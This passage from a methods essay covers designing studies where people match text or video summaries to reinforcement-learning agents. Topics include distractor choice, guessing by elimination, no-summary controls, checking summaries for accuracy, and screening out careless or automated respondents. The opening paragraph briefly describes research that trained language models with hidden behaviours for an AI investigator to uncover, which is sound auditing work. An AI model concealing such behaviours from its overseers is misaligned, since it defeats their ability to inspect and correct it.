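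A similar problem arose with language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator various tools for finding them. The investigator had to name each behaviour without a list of options. Some tools that produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone did not make the investigator more successful. It sometimes used a tool too little or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. Human inspectors could have the same problems with an explanation that had done well in a matching study.

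An explanation meant for inspection should therefore also be given an open test, in which people describe any fault they find in their own words. Some of the agents should have no planted fault. Every agent in these two studies had one, so neither study could show how often an inspector would report a fault in an agent that was working properly.

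## Choosing the distractor agents and the video clips

With the same summary, people can identify the target almost perfectly when the distractors move at random, but do little better than guessing when the distractors were trained in nearly the same way as the target. A result such as "80% correct" therefore depends on both the summary and the distractors.

The experiments in *I Don't Think So* show how much the choice of agents matters. The researchers first confirmed that HIGHLIGHTS videos helped people compare Frogger agents whose skills differed widely. In the main experiment, where all three agents played reasonably well, people watching the same kind of video struggled to pick the better one. For the driving experiment, the researchers dropped the pair of agents with the most similar rewards to keep the session short. That was sensible, but it probably also removed the hardest comparison.

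### When one option is easy to spot

Of the three Unlock agents, the random one is by far the easiest to recognise. Imagine a reader who can tell orderly behaviour from disorderly behaviour but notices nothing else, and suppose that all three agents appear as options in every trial. This reader always gets the random agent right. When the summary describes one of the trained agents, the reader rules out the random one and guesses between the other two. The average accuracy is:

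(1 + ½ + ½) / 3 = 2/3

This is twice the chance level, even though the reader can't tell the two trained agents apart. One half would therefore be a stricter benchmark than one third for the two trials with a trained target.

The calculation applies to the SySLLM study only if its trials reused the same three agents, and neither version of the paper confirms this. *From Actions to Words* mentions the correct agent "plus two distractors". The preprint by Admoni and colleagues calls the distractors different, unrelated agents and doesn't name them. Reuse still seems likely, because participants could have ruled out agents from the study's other environments by the scenery, such as lava on the floor. Anyone reusing the design should check the videos in the study's online materials.

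The researchers had a good reason to include the random agent, since they wanted to see how a language model would summarise behaviour with no clear pattern. A study can keep such an agent and report its trial separately. It would also help to add a second disorderly agent, such as one that acts at random but moves forward half the time, because readers would then need more than a general impression of disorder to choose between the two.

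### Guessing by elimination

Each agent was the target once in the SySLLM study. Participants who assume that answers never repeat can rule out agents they chose in earlier trials, if they recognise those agents when they reappear.

Someone who guesses blindly but never repeats a choice is putting the three agents in a random order. Of the six possible orders, one gives three correct answers, three give exactly one and two give none. Nobody can score exactly two, because two correct answers leave only the correct agent for the remaining trial.

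| Participant | None correct | One correct | Two correct | Three correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently in each trial | 8/27 | 12/27 | 6/27 | 1/27 | 1 |
| Guesses but never repeats a choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Spots the random agent and guesses independently otherwise | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Spots the random agent and never repeats a choice | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

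Avoiding repeats leaves these average scores unchanged, but it makes a perfect score much more likely. This study paid a bonus for three correct answers, so a participant who avoided repeats but could identify only the random agent would have had a 50% chance of earning it.

Elimination can also raise the average for people who understand only some of the summaries. Someone who correctly matches the first two gets the third right even if its text is useless. Mistakes also carry over, since a wrong choice in the first trial uses up an answer the participant will need later.

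Telling people the correct answer after each trial would make this much worse. Someone guessing blindly would have a one in three chance of being right in the first trial and a one in two chance in the second, and would know the answer in the third, for an average accuracy of 61%. Participants should therefore get no feedback until they have finished.

A more thorough remedy is to draw the target at random for every trial, with replacement, so that an agent can be the answer more than once. The probability of guessing all three correctly is then 1/27, whether or not the guesser avoids repeats. With only three agents, however, about one participant in nine would get the same target three times. A pool of eight or ten agents makes this rare and lets the distractors change between trials. If a target comes up again, it should appear in new clips.

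Participants also need to know that answers can repeat, or some will keep ruling out agents they have already chosen and make avoidable mistakes. *I Don't Think So* didn't tell participants whether an agent appeared in more than one comparison. This may have discouraged people from linking their answers, but it couldn't stop them from recognising an agent from an earlier comparison.

### Grading the distractors

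A useful set of distractors includes some that are easy to tell apart from the described agent and some that are hard, and the researcher should know what makes each one hard. The researcher should first match the distractors to the described agent on success rate and episode length, because viewers can see both without understanding how an agent behaves. In Unlock, the random agent never opens the door, so viewers can rule it out whenever a clip shows the door opening.

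A researcher could match the two trained agents by stopping a wide-view agent's training early, when it succeeds about as often as the short-sighted one and takes about as long to finish. The researcher would need to watch this agent closely, since a half-trained agent may have odd behaviors of its own.

Speed is a fair cue if the summary is meant to tell people how quickly an agent works. But if the researcher wants to know whether people understood how the agent searches, a difference in speed could let them identify the agent without that understanding. A researcher who wants to test both can include some trials in which the agents differ in speed and others in which they don't.

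The next step is to vary one trait at a time. In *I Don't Think So*, one of the two weaker Frogger agents differed from the expert only in its view of oncoming cars, and the other only in its amount of training. Comparing either one with the expert is therefore easy to interpret, but the two weaker agents differ from each other in both respects.

The trained Unlock agents were meant to differ in how far they could see, but they may also have differed in how long they were trained. The preprint's list of settings gives 2 million training steps for the goal-directed agent and 1 million for the short-sighted one. *From Actions to Words* gives 1 million for both. If the preprint is right, some of the gap in performance could come from the extra training.

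For a summary of the goal-directed agent, which sees an area of 7 by 7 squares, a graded set could look like this:

| Distractor | Main difference from the target | What the reader has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | It has no strategy | Whether the behaviour is orderly |
| Agent with a 3 by 3 view | It sees much less | That it searches more, or takes longer |
| Agent with a 5 by 5 view | It sees slightly less | When it first reacts to a key |
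| Second copy of the target, trained from a different random start | None intended | Small habits, if there are any |

The last row needs little extra work, because researchers often train several copies of an agent to check that their results are stable. *From Actions to Words* reports three training runs for each MiniGrid agent. A second copy is a poor distractor for ordinary trials, since the summary may be equally true of it, but a few trials with one are a useful check. If people reliably pick the intended copy, either the copies have learned different habits or something in the clips reveals the answer.

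### Measuring how often agents disagree

Agents with similar scores can still behave differently, so the researcher should also compare their choices directly. DISAGREEMENTS, the method from *I Don't Think So*, finds situations in which two agents would act differently. It follows each agent in turn, because the agent being followed determines which situations come up. *I Don't Think So* uses this method to find clips, but the share of steps on which two agents disagree could also measure how similar they are.

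They made their agents always take the action with the highest Q-value. The Unlock agents choose actions by probability, so even two identical agents would sometimes act differently in the same situation. A better measure for such agents compares the probabilities themselves:

d(s) = ½ Σ |π₁(a|s) − π₂(a|s)|, summed over all actions a.

Here π₁(a|s) is the probability that the first agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, given what it can see there, and π₂(a|s) is the corresponding probability for the second agent. The difference is 0 if the agents have identical probabilities and 1 if they have no possible action in common. If a trained agent is certain to move forward and a random agent gives each of six actions a probability of one sixth, the difference is 5/6. Averaging this difference over the situations each agent meets gives a single figure for the pair.

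A high figure doesn't guarantee that viewers will see a difference. As *I Don't Think So* points out, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, yet both end up in the same place a few seconds later. DISAGREEMENTS ranks such cases low because they make little difference to the outcome. In a matching task, however, the side on which a car overtakes could identify the agent, provided the summary mentions it. The researcher should therefore check how far apart the agents' paths are on screen, as well as how much their outcomes differ.

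### Checking that only one answer fits

Researchers should also check each claim in the summary against every option. For example, the claim that the goal-directed agent heads for a key once it has seen one also fits the short-sighted agent, but the claim about its typical episode length does not. If no claim distinguishes the target from a distractor, participants have no fair way to choose between them using the summary, however different the two policies are.

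This check is particularly important when a language model writes the options. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 20 participants made 400 judgements about which of four objectives best described a set of inputs and responses. A language model had written the three incorrect objectives after reading the same inputs and responses. This method is good for producing plausible distractors, but one of them may be partly true.

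### Piloting with people and with models

Researchers can't rely on their own sense of which agents look different. Towers and colleagues designed their Ms. Pac-Man goals to produce visibly different behaviour and gave every agent the same network and amount of training, but participants still confused the dot-eating agent with the pill-and-ghost agent.

A pilot should record which wrong option people choose as well as how often they are right. If nobody picks one of the distractors, the trial is effectively a choice between two videos. With 30 answers per trial, the margin of error for accuracy is up to 18 percentage points. This sample is large enough to find trials that are far too easy or hard, but not to rank trials of similar difficulty.

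Language models that can process images or video could screen a larger number of trials first. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, used 14 models in place of people in adaptations of five studies of explanations. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, since the rankings could agree even when the scores were quite different.

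The same reasoning applies to distractors. Suppose people would score 80% against an easy distractor and 60% against a hard one. A model that scores 85% and 75% still gets the order right. But if people would score 65% and 60%, a model with the same errors would score 70% and 75% and reverse the order. A model is therefore more likely to rank two distractors correctly when the difference in difficulty is large.

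The results support this caution. In one of the five studies, people used different explanations to improve a classifier, and their results were fairly similar across explanations. Twelve of the 14 models gave rankings positively related to the human ranking, but the relationship was clear for only five of them. None of the five studies involved matching summaries to videos of agents, so a researcher would need to test this use of the models separately.

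Kenny and colleagues also replaced a well-known formula for blood alcohol with invented data, because the formula was probably in the models' training data. A model's training data could similarly include much more about a popular test environment, or even a published study's materials, than participants have seen.

Models may be more useful for finding flaws in a trial than for predicting scores. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading models' reasoning to check whether they interpret a question as the researcher intended. In a matching pilot, a model's stated reason for choosing a video might be that it was the only one in which the door opened. That explanation may not reflect how the model really chose, but the researcher can check the clips for the cue and fix the trial before anyone takes part.

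Researchers used stand-ins for human readers before language models existed. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* used simulated users that tried to reconstruct an agent's policy from examples of its actions. In some environments, a summary worked only if its designers had correctly assumed how the user would generalise from the examples. A language model that generalises differently from people could make a trial look easier or harder than it is for them.

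*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and shallow judgement that kept it from simulating them accurately. GPT-4o is now an old model, and writing style is a different task, but newer models need the same comparison with people. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to test explanations at a larger scale, and treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people. It is reasonable to use models in the same way here, to screen the trials before using a human pilot to decide which ones to keep.

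### Choosing the clips

The clips should come from episodes that were not used to make the summary. Otherwise, participants given a video summary might recognise a scene they had already seen, which participants given a text could not do. The simplest way to prevent this is to set aside separate runs of each agent before making any summaries. *From Actions to Words* gives the length of its clips but doesn't explain how the researchers selected them.

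All the options in a trial should start from the same layout, with the agent, key and door in the same places. If the short-sighted agent starts next to the key and the goal-directed agent starts across the room, the short-sighted one may look more efficient. *I Don't Think So* makes the related point that when separate video summaries show agents in different situations, viewers can't see how one agent would have handled the other's situation.

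In easy layouts, where the key is right in front of both trained agents, they may take the same route and show no difference. Layouts in which only the goal-directed agent can see the key at the start are more informative. But using only those layouts would exaggerate how different the agents usually look, so researchers should include some ordinary layouts and report how they chose the layouts.

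A single clip can mislead even when the layout is fair. In the driving experiment, one agent's reward encouraged it to drive fast while keeping its distance from the car in front. In some clips, its lane happened to be empty, so it drove faster than the comparison agent and seemed to put less weight on keeping its distance. Showing several short clips of each agent reduces the effect of such accidents. The researcher should also give different sets of clips to different participants, because if everyone sees the same three videos, the result may depend more on those videos than on the agents.

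How much footage people need depends on how often the distinguishing behaviour occurs. If it occurs in a proportion *p* of episodes, the probability of seeing it at least once in *k* independent episodes is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The short-sighted agent fails in 23% of episodes, so viewers would need to see nine episodes to have a 90% chance of seeing it fail at least once. But the goal-directed agent fails in 7% of episodes, which gives it a 48% chance of failing at least once in nine. Failure is therefore a weak clue even in a long video, whereas viewers might need only one or two episodes to see a habit that appears in nearly every episode.

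Longer clips can also introduce shortcuts. A 20-second clip has to run at 3.5 steps per second to show a full 70-step failure. At that speed, continuous footage of the goal-directed agent would show it opening about three doors on average, compared with about one for the short-sighted agent and none for the random agent. Participants could then tell the agents apart by counting doors. Showing the same number of steps from the start of each episode, and stopping before most episodes end, would remove much of this cue. The clips still have to be long enough for the agents to start searching. They should all run at the same speed, with any score or step counter hidden.

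### Trials without the right answer

Admoni and colleagues, Towers and colleagues, and Hong all included the target in every trial. Participants can then choose the closest option even if it doesn't fit the summary well. Outside the laboratory, people may need to notice that a description no longer fits an agent, for example after a company has updated the agent. A study can test whether participants notice a mismatch by adding a "none of these" option and leaving the target out of some trials.

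The task needs both a "none of these" option and some trials in which no video shows the target agent. If "none of these" is never correct, participants may learn to ignore it. If the target is missing but participants have to pick a video anyway, researchers can't tell from their answers whether they noticed. The instructions should say that some trials have no matching video, without saying how many.

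With three videos and a "none of these" option, it makes sense to leave the target out of a quarter of the trials. Someone who always answers "none of these" is then right 25% of the time. Someone who always picks a video at random is right in one third of the remaining three quarters, which is also 25%. Blind guessers therefore get the same average score however often they choose "none of these".

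Trials with and without the target need separate scores. Suppose a study has nine trials with the target and three without. One participant identifies eight of the nine targets but wrongly picks a video in the other three trials. Another identifies five targets and correctly answers "none of these" three times. Both score eight out of twelve, but the first is better at finding the described agent and the second at noticing its absence.

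In a trial without the target, the agent that replaces it should be about as hard to rule out as the other distractors, but the summary must be clearly wrong about it. A participant who reads that the agent heads for the key could reasonably choose a short-sighted agent that does the same, and marking that answer wrong would be unfair. These trials also take participants' time, so they are hard to fit into a study with only three trials per person. They are most worthwhile when the summary's intended users will have to decide whether it still describes the agent in front of them.

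## Checking that the summary produced the answer

Suppose 60% of participants pick the right video out of three. That is well above the one third expected from guessing, but they might have done just as well without the summary. For example, the target may look more purposeful than the distractors, and participants may assume that researchers would describe an agent that works. Asking people who haven't seen the summary to choose among the same videos would show whether it helped.

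### What people get right without an explanation

Earlier research on image-recognition networks shows how much this matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) studied single units, small parts of a network that respond strongly to some images and weakly to others. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit. They then saw two copies of a new photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

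People who saw synthetic reference images, which a computer had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, were right about 67% of the time. A control group with no reference images was right about 60% of the time, so the explanation can account for only seven of the 17 percentage points above chance. People did about as well with other kinds of reference images, including ordinary photographs.

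The researchers also scored simple rules that ignore the unit. One was to choose the copy in which the square hid less of the main object, and another was to choose the copy whose square covered the plainer patch. Each was right about 63% of the time, so a participant could do better than chance without learning anything about the unit.

Even the seven points may not come entirely from the reference images. Participants who had the images were excluded unless they got a full block of practice trials right within five attempts. The control group didn't have to pass the practice trials, because they had no obvious answer without references. The requirement may therefore have removed weaker participants from the explanation groups only. The control group also took about half as long and earned $0.70 instead of $1.95.

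The control score depends heavily on the options. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier laboratory experiment in which ten people chose between two different photographs instead of two copies of one. Participants scored close to chance without reference images, 82% with synthetic ones and 92% with natural ones.

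Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) copied the task with the covered photographs in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. In their pilot with 42 people, by contrast, the control group was right 83% of the time. In many trials, one square covered only background, which made the answer obvious. The researchers changed the photographs so that this square covered a different object or another part of the same one.

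In the main study, people who saw synthetic images made with an older method did not do significantly better than the control group. Images made with the researchers' new method roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, or a little more. With the original photographs, no explanation could have improved much on the control score.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested a different control in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. In the version of the task they examined, participants see images that strongly activate a unit alongside images that barely activate it. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which revealed almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could sometimes rule out an option by working out what the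 unit did not respond to.

The difference between these two baselines affects how the networks compare. An earlier study rated ResNet-50 easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with 83% accuracy against 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline, the order reversed, with gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve, and each gain is about 57% of the possible improvement. ResNet-50 loses its lead on either calculation, but ViT-B/32 is clearly ahead only on the first.

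### Three control conditions

A matching study can use three kinds of control, each of which tests a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | What participants receive | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | Only the videos | The videos give the answer away |
| Summary of another agent | A real summary that doesn't describe the target | Any summary from this environment leads people to the target |
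| Generic text of equal length | Statements that are true of every agent in the trial | Reading about the task is enough to improve people's choices |

In the no-summary condition, the researcher tells participants that a summary describes one of the three agents and asks them to guess which. The instructions, videos and bonus should be the same as in the main groups.

Summaries from the same environment are often similar. In Unlock, the summaries of both trained agents mention keys and doors, so a reader of either might choose the agent that looks most competent. To test this, a researcher could keep the goal-directed agent as the target but show people the summary of a trained agent that isn't among the options. If they choose the target as often as people who read the correct summary, the details of the correct summary aren't helping.

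A stricter version gives people the summary of one of the distractors. Those who follow the summary should choose that distractor, and fewer people should choose the original target than in the no-summary condition.

The generic text plays the same role as the placebic explanations in the chess and Social Security experiments. For Unlock, it might explain that the agent can turn, move forward and pick things up, and that an episode ends after 70 steps. It takes as long to read as the real summary and reminds people of the rules, but gives them no reason to pick one option over another. A study of video summaries needs an equivalent, such as tutorial footage of the same length.

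If a researcher can include only one control, it should usually be the no-summary condition, because it is quick to run and a single group can serve as the baseline for both text and video. *From Actions to Words* had none of the three controls and compared its participants only with random guessing, so its results show that people could identify the agents, but not how much either kind of summary contributed. Dividing the same 192 people into three groups would have left 64 in each instead of 96, but having a baseline would have justified the smaller groups.

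### Functional size

Psychologists who study eyewitness evidence have a useful measure of how much the options reveal about the answer. To test whether a police line-up is fair, they show it to people who never saw the crime and know at most a brief description of the culprit. If the suspect stands out, many of these people will pick him. The functional size of the line-up is the number of people asked divided by the number who pick the suspect.

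The same calculation works for a matching trial. If 60 people see three videos without a summary and 30 pick the target, the functional size is 60 / 30 = 2. The trial works like one with two options, so the score to beat is 50% rather than 33%. If 20 people pick the target, the functional size is three, which matches the number of videos. If only ten do, it is six, which means that people tend to avoid the target when they have no summary.

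An estimate from 60 people is rough. If 30 of them pick the target, the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 63%, which gives a functional size between 1.6 and 2.7.

All the image studies offered two options, but most of their trials worked like trials with fewer:

| Study | Control | Control accuracy | Functional size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | No reference images | Close to 50% | About 2 |
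| Zimmermann and colleagues | No reference images | 60% | 1.7 |
| Fel and colleagues, pilot | No synthetic images | 83% | 1.2 |
| Colin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Nearly uninformative images | 60.0% | 1.7 |
| Colin and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | Nearly uninformative images | 53.6% | 1.9 |

These figures are averages, and individual trials may have been much better or worse. Functional size also doesn't show how people divided their choices among the distractors. A functional size of two could mean that each of the two distractors attracted a quarter of the choices, or that one attracted half and the other none. A study should report the number of choices for every option.

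Researchers can cancel out people's preferences on average by keeping the same three videos together and making each one the target for a third of participants. Suppose that, without a summary, 50% of people choose video A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. Their accuracy is 50% when A is the target, 30% when B is and 20% when C is, which averages to one third. The Ms. Pac-Man study of goals applied the same principle by pairing every game position with all four goals. But researchers still need a no-summary score for a particular agent to support a claim about how well people identify it.

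### Shortcuts in the summary

Some shortcuts come from the agents and clips on offer, but others come from the summary itself or from its resemblance to the options.

The most obvious giveaway is a label. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph, often of a bird, with four possible classifications by a network and an explanation for each. Participants had to pick the correct classification. The researchers hid the class names because anyone who recognised what was in the photograph could otherwise have answered without the explanations. In a matching study, the summary should likewise call every agent "the agent", because a name such as "short-sighted agent" would be a strong hint.

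Kim and colleagues compared their results with the 25% expected from guessing instead of running a group without explanations. They reasoned that such a group would have had no relevant information once the names were removed. That reasoning doesn't apply to matching, because the videos contain plenty of clues even without a summary.

Participants can also identify the agent from the numbers in the text alone. A participant who reads how many steps the agent typically needs could ignore everything else and time how long each agent takes to open the door. To measure this effect, the researcher can give some participants a version without numbers. If accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, for example, the descriptions of how the agent behaves helped participants less than the first score suggested.

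Because video summaries look like the options, participants may also match them by scenery and ignore the agent. For example, the summary and one of the options may both show a yellow key in the top corner, even when the clips come from separate episodes. Researchers can address this by changing the colours and layouts between the summary and the options.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their 2021 study. Participants might only have been classifying objects if a unit's reference images mostly showed the same kind of object as the new photograph. The researchers compared the images' category labels and found little overlap.

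Their simple rules are also worth copying. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can score a rule such as "choose the clip in which the door opens first", or write a program that picks the option whose frames look most like those in the video summary. If such a rule does well, participants could be using it too. Participants' written reasons for their choices can help show whether they are.

### Giving both formats the same chance

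In *From Actions to Words*, the text summary drew on 50 episodes of each agent, while the video summary drew on 300. This is reasonable for comparing two complete methods, each with the amount of material it normally uses. But it makes it harder to tell whether people learn more from text or from video, since the two summaries might cover different events.

The language model had 50 episodes to work from and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had 300, but it isn't clear which format this difference favoured. The goal-directed agent fails in 7% of episodes, so 50 episodes would contain three or four failures and 300 would contain about 21. The language model's summary could mention the failures or give their frequency. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had more failures to choose from, but its video could show only 20 moments and not how often the agent fails.

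A comparison of formats should therefore use the same episodes for both. The researcher should either remove statistics such as the average number of steps from the text or add them to the video as captions. Participants should have the same time limit with either format, and the researcher should record how long they spend.

Researchers may have to change explanation formats to compare them fairly. HIVE tested a network called ProtoTree, which classifies an image through a series of up to ten yes-or-no decisions. People in the pilot found the full series overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. The result therefore applies to the simplified explanation. The same would be true of a matching study that cut a seven-point summary to three points.

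### Checking that the summary is true

A false summary may even help readers identify its agent better than a true one. Suppose a summary of the goal-directed agent reads, "It opens the door within ten steps every time, because it remembers where the keys were in earlier episodes." Both claims are false, but a reader who concludes that the agent is fast will correctly choose the fastest one. The exaggeration might help more than the true average of about 17 steps because it makes the difference in speed more obvious.

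To check SySLLM's summaries, the researchers recruited graduate students with experience of training reinforcement learning agents. Three experts watched a 120-second video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, following much the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into key points, each making a single claim, and compared them using two measures:

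- **Recall** is the share of an expert's points that also appear in SySLLM's summary. Low recall means that the summary leaves out things the expert noticed.
- **Precision** is the share of SySLLM's points that the experts accept. Low precision means that the summary contains claims the experts consider wrong.

A full match counts as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and anything else as 0. If an expert makes five points and the summary covers three fully and one partly, recall is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. If the summary makes four points and the expert accepts three fully and one partly, precision is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875.

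SySLLM's average recall was 0.840 and its average precision 0.839. Because partial matches earn half a point, that precision could mean that 84% of the claims were right and 16% wrong, or that 68% were right, 32% partly right and none wrong. A study should report the numbers of right, partly right and wrong claims separately.

*From Actions to Words* describes both measures as "consistently above 0.8", which is true only of the overall averages. Five of the 16 averages for individual agents were below 0.8. The lowest was recall for the goal-directed agent, at 0.687, with the three experts' scores ranging from 0.500 to 0.917. The averages cover eight agents and leave out the random Unlock agent, even though it was the target in one of the three matching trials.

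The precision scores may also be too high. To calculate them, the researchers asked experts whether they agreed with the claims that the experts had not made themselves. People tend to accept explanations they are shown. In one of the HIVE studies, participants saw one classification at a time, with a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that had influenced it. They believed 72.4% of the correct classifications but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

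Those participants were ordinary online workers, and experts may be more critical. A simple test would be to mix in some false claims, perhaps from another agent's summary, and count how many the experts reject.

A researcher can check some claims without an expert, for example by calculating the average number of steps from the agent's log or counting how often it turns right when it reaches a wall. This is more reliable than asking someone to judge from a two-minute video, especially when the claim is about how consistent the agent is across episodes.

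### Careless and automated respondents

Careless participants make a summary look less useful than it is. If attentive participants score 80% on a task with three options, and a fifth of all participants click at random, overall accuracy falls to about 71%. Online studies can lose a lot of data for this reason. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, but only about 76,000 passed all their checks. They rejected more than 10,000 responses only because the person had already taken part. Colin and colleagues, who recruited through Prolific and used different checks, kept 377 of about 440 participants.

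A quiz or a few practice trials can show whether people understand the task. Catch trials, which have an obvious answer, show whether they are still paying attention. In a matching study, the summary on a catch trial might state that the agent never moves, when only one video shows an agent that stays still. People in the no-summary condition need a different version, such as an instruction to pick the video in which nothing moves.

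Researchers should fix the rules for excluding participants before they collect any data, or they may be tempted to choose the rules that give the best result. The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues kept participants with reference images only if they:

- got every trial in a practice block right within five attempts
- answered at least two of the three catch trials correctly
- chose each side of the screen at least once
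- spent at least 20 seconds on the instructions
- took between 90 and 900 seconds overall.

None of these rules depends on how well people did in the main trials. Fel and colleagues, by contrast, excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance. Some may have chosen the wrong image because they misunderstood the question. But up to one in 20 people who guess would also score that low, and removing only the unluckiest guessers raises the average score.

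Automated respondents are a newer problem. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that AI agents can now pass ordinary attention checks about as well as people, and that they can answer by reading a webpage's underlying structure. If a video file is called "random_agent.mp4", an AI agent may find the answer in the page's code, where human participants wouldn't notice it, so files need neutral names.

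Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most respondents on well-run platforms are still human. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents could pass. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a quicker visual test, in which people report a hidden value. Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 answered correctly, in about 11 seconds on average. Such tests need regular updating because newer AI agents may pass them.

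Researchers can't rely on noticing AI-assisted submissions when they review the data. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that they routinely gain approval. Software that detects AI-written text can help check the reasons participants give, but a participant might write the reason and let a model choose the video.

Even a few automated respondents could distort a comparison between text and video summaries. Suppose people score 60% with either format and 5% of respondents are AI agents. If these agents can match a text summary to a video 95% of the time but have to guess when the summary is a video, the text group will score about 62% and the video group about 59%. The researcher would see a three-point gap that had nothing to do with how well people understood the summaries.

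## Assigning participants and ordering the material

After choosing the summaries, options and controls, a researcher still has to decide who sees which material and in what order. For example, a researcher might want to compare written and video summaries of the same agents. In a between-participants study, the researcher randomly assigns each person to one format for all trials and compares the two groups' scores. In a within-participants study, everyone does some trials with text and some with video, and the researcher compares each person's scores on the two formats.

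People differ in how good they are at this task, because some read closely or have played many similar games and others rush. Random assignment spreads the skilled participants across the two groups, but never perfectly evenly, and an uneven split can look like a difference between the formats. In a within-participants study, skilled participants should do well with both formats, so most of their advantage disappears when the researcher subtracts each person's score on one format from their score on the other.

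The advantage of the between-participants design is that nobody learns anything from the other format. In a within-participants design, someone who has read that the short-sighted agent follows the right-hand wall still knows this when they later see a video summary of the same agent. This influence of earlier material on later answers is called carry-over. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe comparisons from economics and psychology in which the two designs sometimes gave the same result and sometimes didn't.

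### How many people each design needs

Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, explains the saving with a formula from a statistics textbook:

N(within) = N(between) × (1 − r) / 2

Here *r* is the correlation between people's scores with text and their scores with video. It is 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other, and close to 1 if the people who do best with one format also do best with the other.

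The formula comes from comparing how much the measured difference would vary by chance in each design. Let σ² be the variance of people's scores (how spread out they are), assumed to be the same for both formats. With N people split equally into two groups, the difference between the group averages has a variance of 4σ²/N. If all N people use both formats, the average of their individual differences has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r)/N. Setting the two variances equal gives the formula. The design in which everyone uses both formats needs half as many people because each person supplies two scores, and fewer still because the subtraction removes whatever the two scores share.

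When r = 0.5, a within-participants study needs a quarter as many people. But the formula assumes that everyone does a full set of trials in each format, which doubles the length of the matching task. If the researcher instead keeps the number of trials per person fixed and gives half of them to each format, each score rests on fewer trials and contains more luck. The multiplier then becomes (1 − r)/(1 + r), provided that two half-length scores correlate equally well whether or not they come from the same format. These are the numbers needed to match a between-participants study of 192 people:

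| Correlation between a person's two scores | Full set of trials in each format | Same number of trials, split between formats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 77 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 22 |

A correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores may be optimistic for a short matching task, because luck has a large effect on a score out of three or six. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 20 people answered six questions with each of two kinds of summary, and the reported averages, spreads and test result imply a correlation of only about 0.2. Even so, a between-participants study with six questions per person would have needed about 50 people for the same precision, about 30 more than this design used.

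### Counterbalancing formats, agents and videos

People improve with practice and get tired, so a trial at the end of a session isn't equivalent to one at the start. Counterbalancing spreads these effects evenly over whatever the researcher wants to compare.

With two formats, half the participants start with text and half with video. If practice adds five points to everyone's score in the second half of the session, each format gets the extra five points from half the participants. Both averages rise by 2.5 points, so the difference between them stays the same.

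The order of the agents needs similar treatment. With three agents, a researcher can use a Latin square, a grid in which every agent appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row is the order for one group of participants:

| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal-directed | Random | Short-sighted |
| 2 | Random | Short-sighted | Goal-directed |
| 3 | Short-sighted | Goal-directed | Random |

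Every agent now comes first, second and third equally often, but the square doesn't balance which agent comes immediately before which. These are the immediate sequences it contains:

| Immediate sequence | Times in the square |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed, then random | 2 |
| Random, then short-sighted | 2 |
| Short-sighted, then goal-directed | 2 |
| Random, then goal-directed | 0 |
| Short-sighted, then random | 0 |
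| Goal-directed, then short-sighted | 0 |

Only the random agent ever comes immediately before the short-sighted one. This could matter, because the short-sighted agent may look purposeful to someone who has just read about random behaviour, and clumsy to someone who has just read about the goal-directed agent. The only other 3 by 3 Latin square, ignoring row order, has the opposite problem, since only the goal-directed agent comes immediately before the short-sighted one. Using both squares gives all six possible orders, so each agent immediately follows each of the others twice.

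The position of the videos on the screen also matters. Suppose half of guessers pick the first video. If the target were always first in the text trials but evenly spread across positions in the video trials, guessers would score 50% with text and 33% with video. The simplest fix is for the survey software to shuffle the three videos separately for each person and each trial. Putting the target in each position exactly once per person would balance the positions better, but participants who noticed could rule out positions, much as they can rule out agents they have already chosen.

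### When one format teaches more than the other

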